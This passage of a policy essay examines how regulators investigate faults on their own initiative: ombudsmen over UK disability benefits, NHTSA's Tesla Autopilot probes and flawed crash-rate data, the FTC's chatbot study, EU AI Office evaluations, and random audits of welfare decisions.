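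In the United Kingdom, two ombudsmen with different powers oversee the same disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which covers the Department for Work and Pensions, cannot begin an investigation without a complaint, and the complaint normally has to come through a member of parliament. Someone who has just accepted a better offer of the benefit has little reason to go to that trouble.

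Northern Ireland runs PIP separately, and in 2018 its ombudsman gained the power to open investigations without a complaint. The ombudsman first used this power to investigate PIP. Staff read claimants' files, and in 2021 the ombudsman reported systemic maladministration. The department and Capita, the company that carried out assessments, had often failed to get or use medical evidence that was available early on, and some people had to go as far as an appeal before anyone considered it.

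That finding bears on the common explanation that agencies concede appeals because claimants produce new evidence. Some of the evidence may be new to the agency only because nobody asked for it earlier. The settlement statistics for England, Scotland and Wales cannot show how often this happens, and the ombudsman there could not find out without a suitable complaint.

### Tesla's crashes and the American road safety agency

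Regulators of AI products have opened some inquiries of their own. In August 2021, NHTSA, the American road safety agency, began investigating Autopilot because Teslas had repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The investigation started with 11 crashes, including the one in Indiana that killed Jenna Monet. A court hearing her family's lawsuit would have focused mainly on her crash, but NHTSA could examine it together with the other ten.

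The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a role. It also demanded information from other carmakers, which it needed for its conclusion that Tesla was unusual in combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the fix. The second investigation was still open in late 2025.

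This is the clearest case so far of an own-motion inquiry dealing with an AI fault that settlements had left unresolved. But it took 28 months to produce a recall, and NHTSA depended on Tesla's data to learn whether Autopilot had been on. Tesla received crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device had gone off, and only if the car could still connect to a mobile network. NHTSA compared this with its national sample of police-reported crashes, in which airbags had gone off only 18% of the time. Tesla's records therefore probably missed a large share of crashes, though the sample could not show how many involved Autopilot.

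NHTSA had earlier been less careful with Tesla's data. In January 2017, it closed a previous Autopilot investigation without finding a defect and reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data behind that figure. The data covered 43,781 cars, but many had a gap in their recorded mileage around the installation.

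Leaving out miles driven before Autosteer was installed makes the earlier crash rate look too high. Suppose a group of cars had 10 crashes in 10 million miles before installation and 10 in 10 million miles afterwards. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing, the rate seems to fall by 40%, from 1.67 crashes per million miles to 1, although the true rate did not change. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the firm calculated that the crash rate had risen by 59%. This shows that NHTSA's figure was unreliable, but it does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars may not have been typical.

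The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate American agency, chooses which car crashes to investigate, but it can only make recommendations, and carmakers do not have to answer them. In 2017, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using systems like Autopilot in conditions the systems were not designed for. The other five replied, but four years later the Board's chair wrote to Elon Musk to complain that Tesla still had not formally done so. The jury in the Benavides case later heard a very similar criticism of Autopilot.

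### Questions for chatbot companies

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's questions cover how the companies make money from user engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Character.AI's later settlement with Megan Garcia and other families did not release it from the order, so the FTC could still learn things the lawsuits would have revealed. The FTC could also compare seven companies, which no single family's lawsuit would have done.

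The FTC had published no findings by the end of 2025 and has no deadline to do so. An earlier study of social media companies under the same power took almost four years to produce a report. By then, a company may be several models past the one that worried the regulator.

The companies also write the answers, and a company that has never measured how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers will have no figures to give. The FTC could better detect that kind of fault if its orders required companies to provide a random sample of conversations in which a young user seemed distressed.

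### Testing a model directly

The European Union's AI Office has a power that would reduce this dependence. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code. The office can use this power when a developer's documents do not settle whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate EU-wide risks. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by alerting the office.

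The office's power to fine a developer that refuses access took effect in August 2026, and no completed evaluation seems to be public yet. If the office uses the power well, it will choose its own test questions, so a developer could not hide the most revealing exchanges the way it might by settling with the users involved.

Tests can show that a model sometimes encourages self-harm in conversations the testers designed, but not how often it has done so with real users or what the company did when those users complained. To learn that, the office would need the company's logs, and it would have to know enough about them to ask for the right ones.

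National regulators will have similar powers over high-risk systems once those rules take effect. For software like Joan's, they will be able to demand the data used to train and test it, but will be able to see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have not been enough.

### Does anyone choose cases at random?

None of these AI inquiries relies on a random audit of a product's decisions or conversations. NHTSA began with known crashes and the FTC with written questions, while the AI Office's power depends on a gap in the evidence or a suspected risk. Such inquiries can therefore investigate suspected faults but are much less likely to find faults nobody suspects.

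The closest thing to a regular audit in EU law is the Digital Services Act's requirement that the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. This will apply to ChatGPT following its addition to the list of these services. Auditors can test samples of the company's records, but the company chooses and pays them, and they may hope to be hired again.

Governments have more experience with random audits in welfare. The British department checks a random sample of benefit claims every year to estimate how much it overpays and underpays. But the sample includes only people who are receiving a benefit, so Joan would not have been in it, because the agency had refused her claim.

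Reviews of America's food assistance programme cover people in her position. States run the programme with federal money and must regularly review random samples of their cases, including refusals and terminations. Federal officials then recheck some of the reviews. States with persistently high payment error rates can face financial penalties, so they have a reason to fix the causes.

States that review their own work have a reason to make the results look better. In 2015, federal auditors found that states had been conducting their reviews in ways that hid errors, sometimes on the advice of consultants. The states had drawn their samples at random, but their own staff decided what counted as an error. The problem was so serious that the government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. Several states later paid to settle allegations that they had manipulated the figures.

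An AI regulator could avoid some of this by drawing the sample itself and having its own staff judge each case. It could require a company to number every decision, conversation or closed complaint. The regulator would choose which numbers to review only after the company had fixed the list. It could check that the list was complete by comparing the total with billing records or server logs.

Privacy is a stronger objection here than for crash reports, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes. The company could remove names before handing over the sample, and the regulator could read it under a duty of confidentiality. Some users would still object to a government official reading what they had written. The regulator would intrude less if it started with complaints that the company's software had closed, since those users had at least asked somebody to look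 at the problem.
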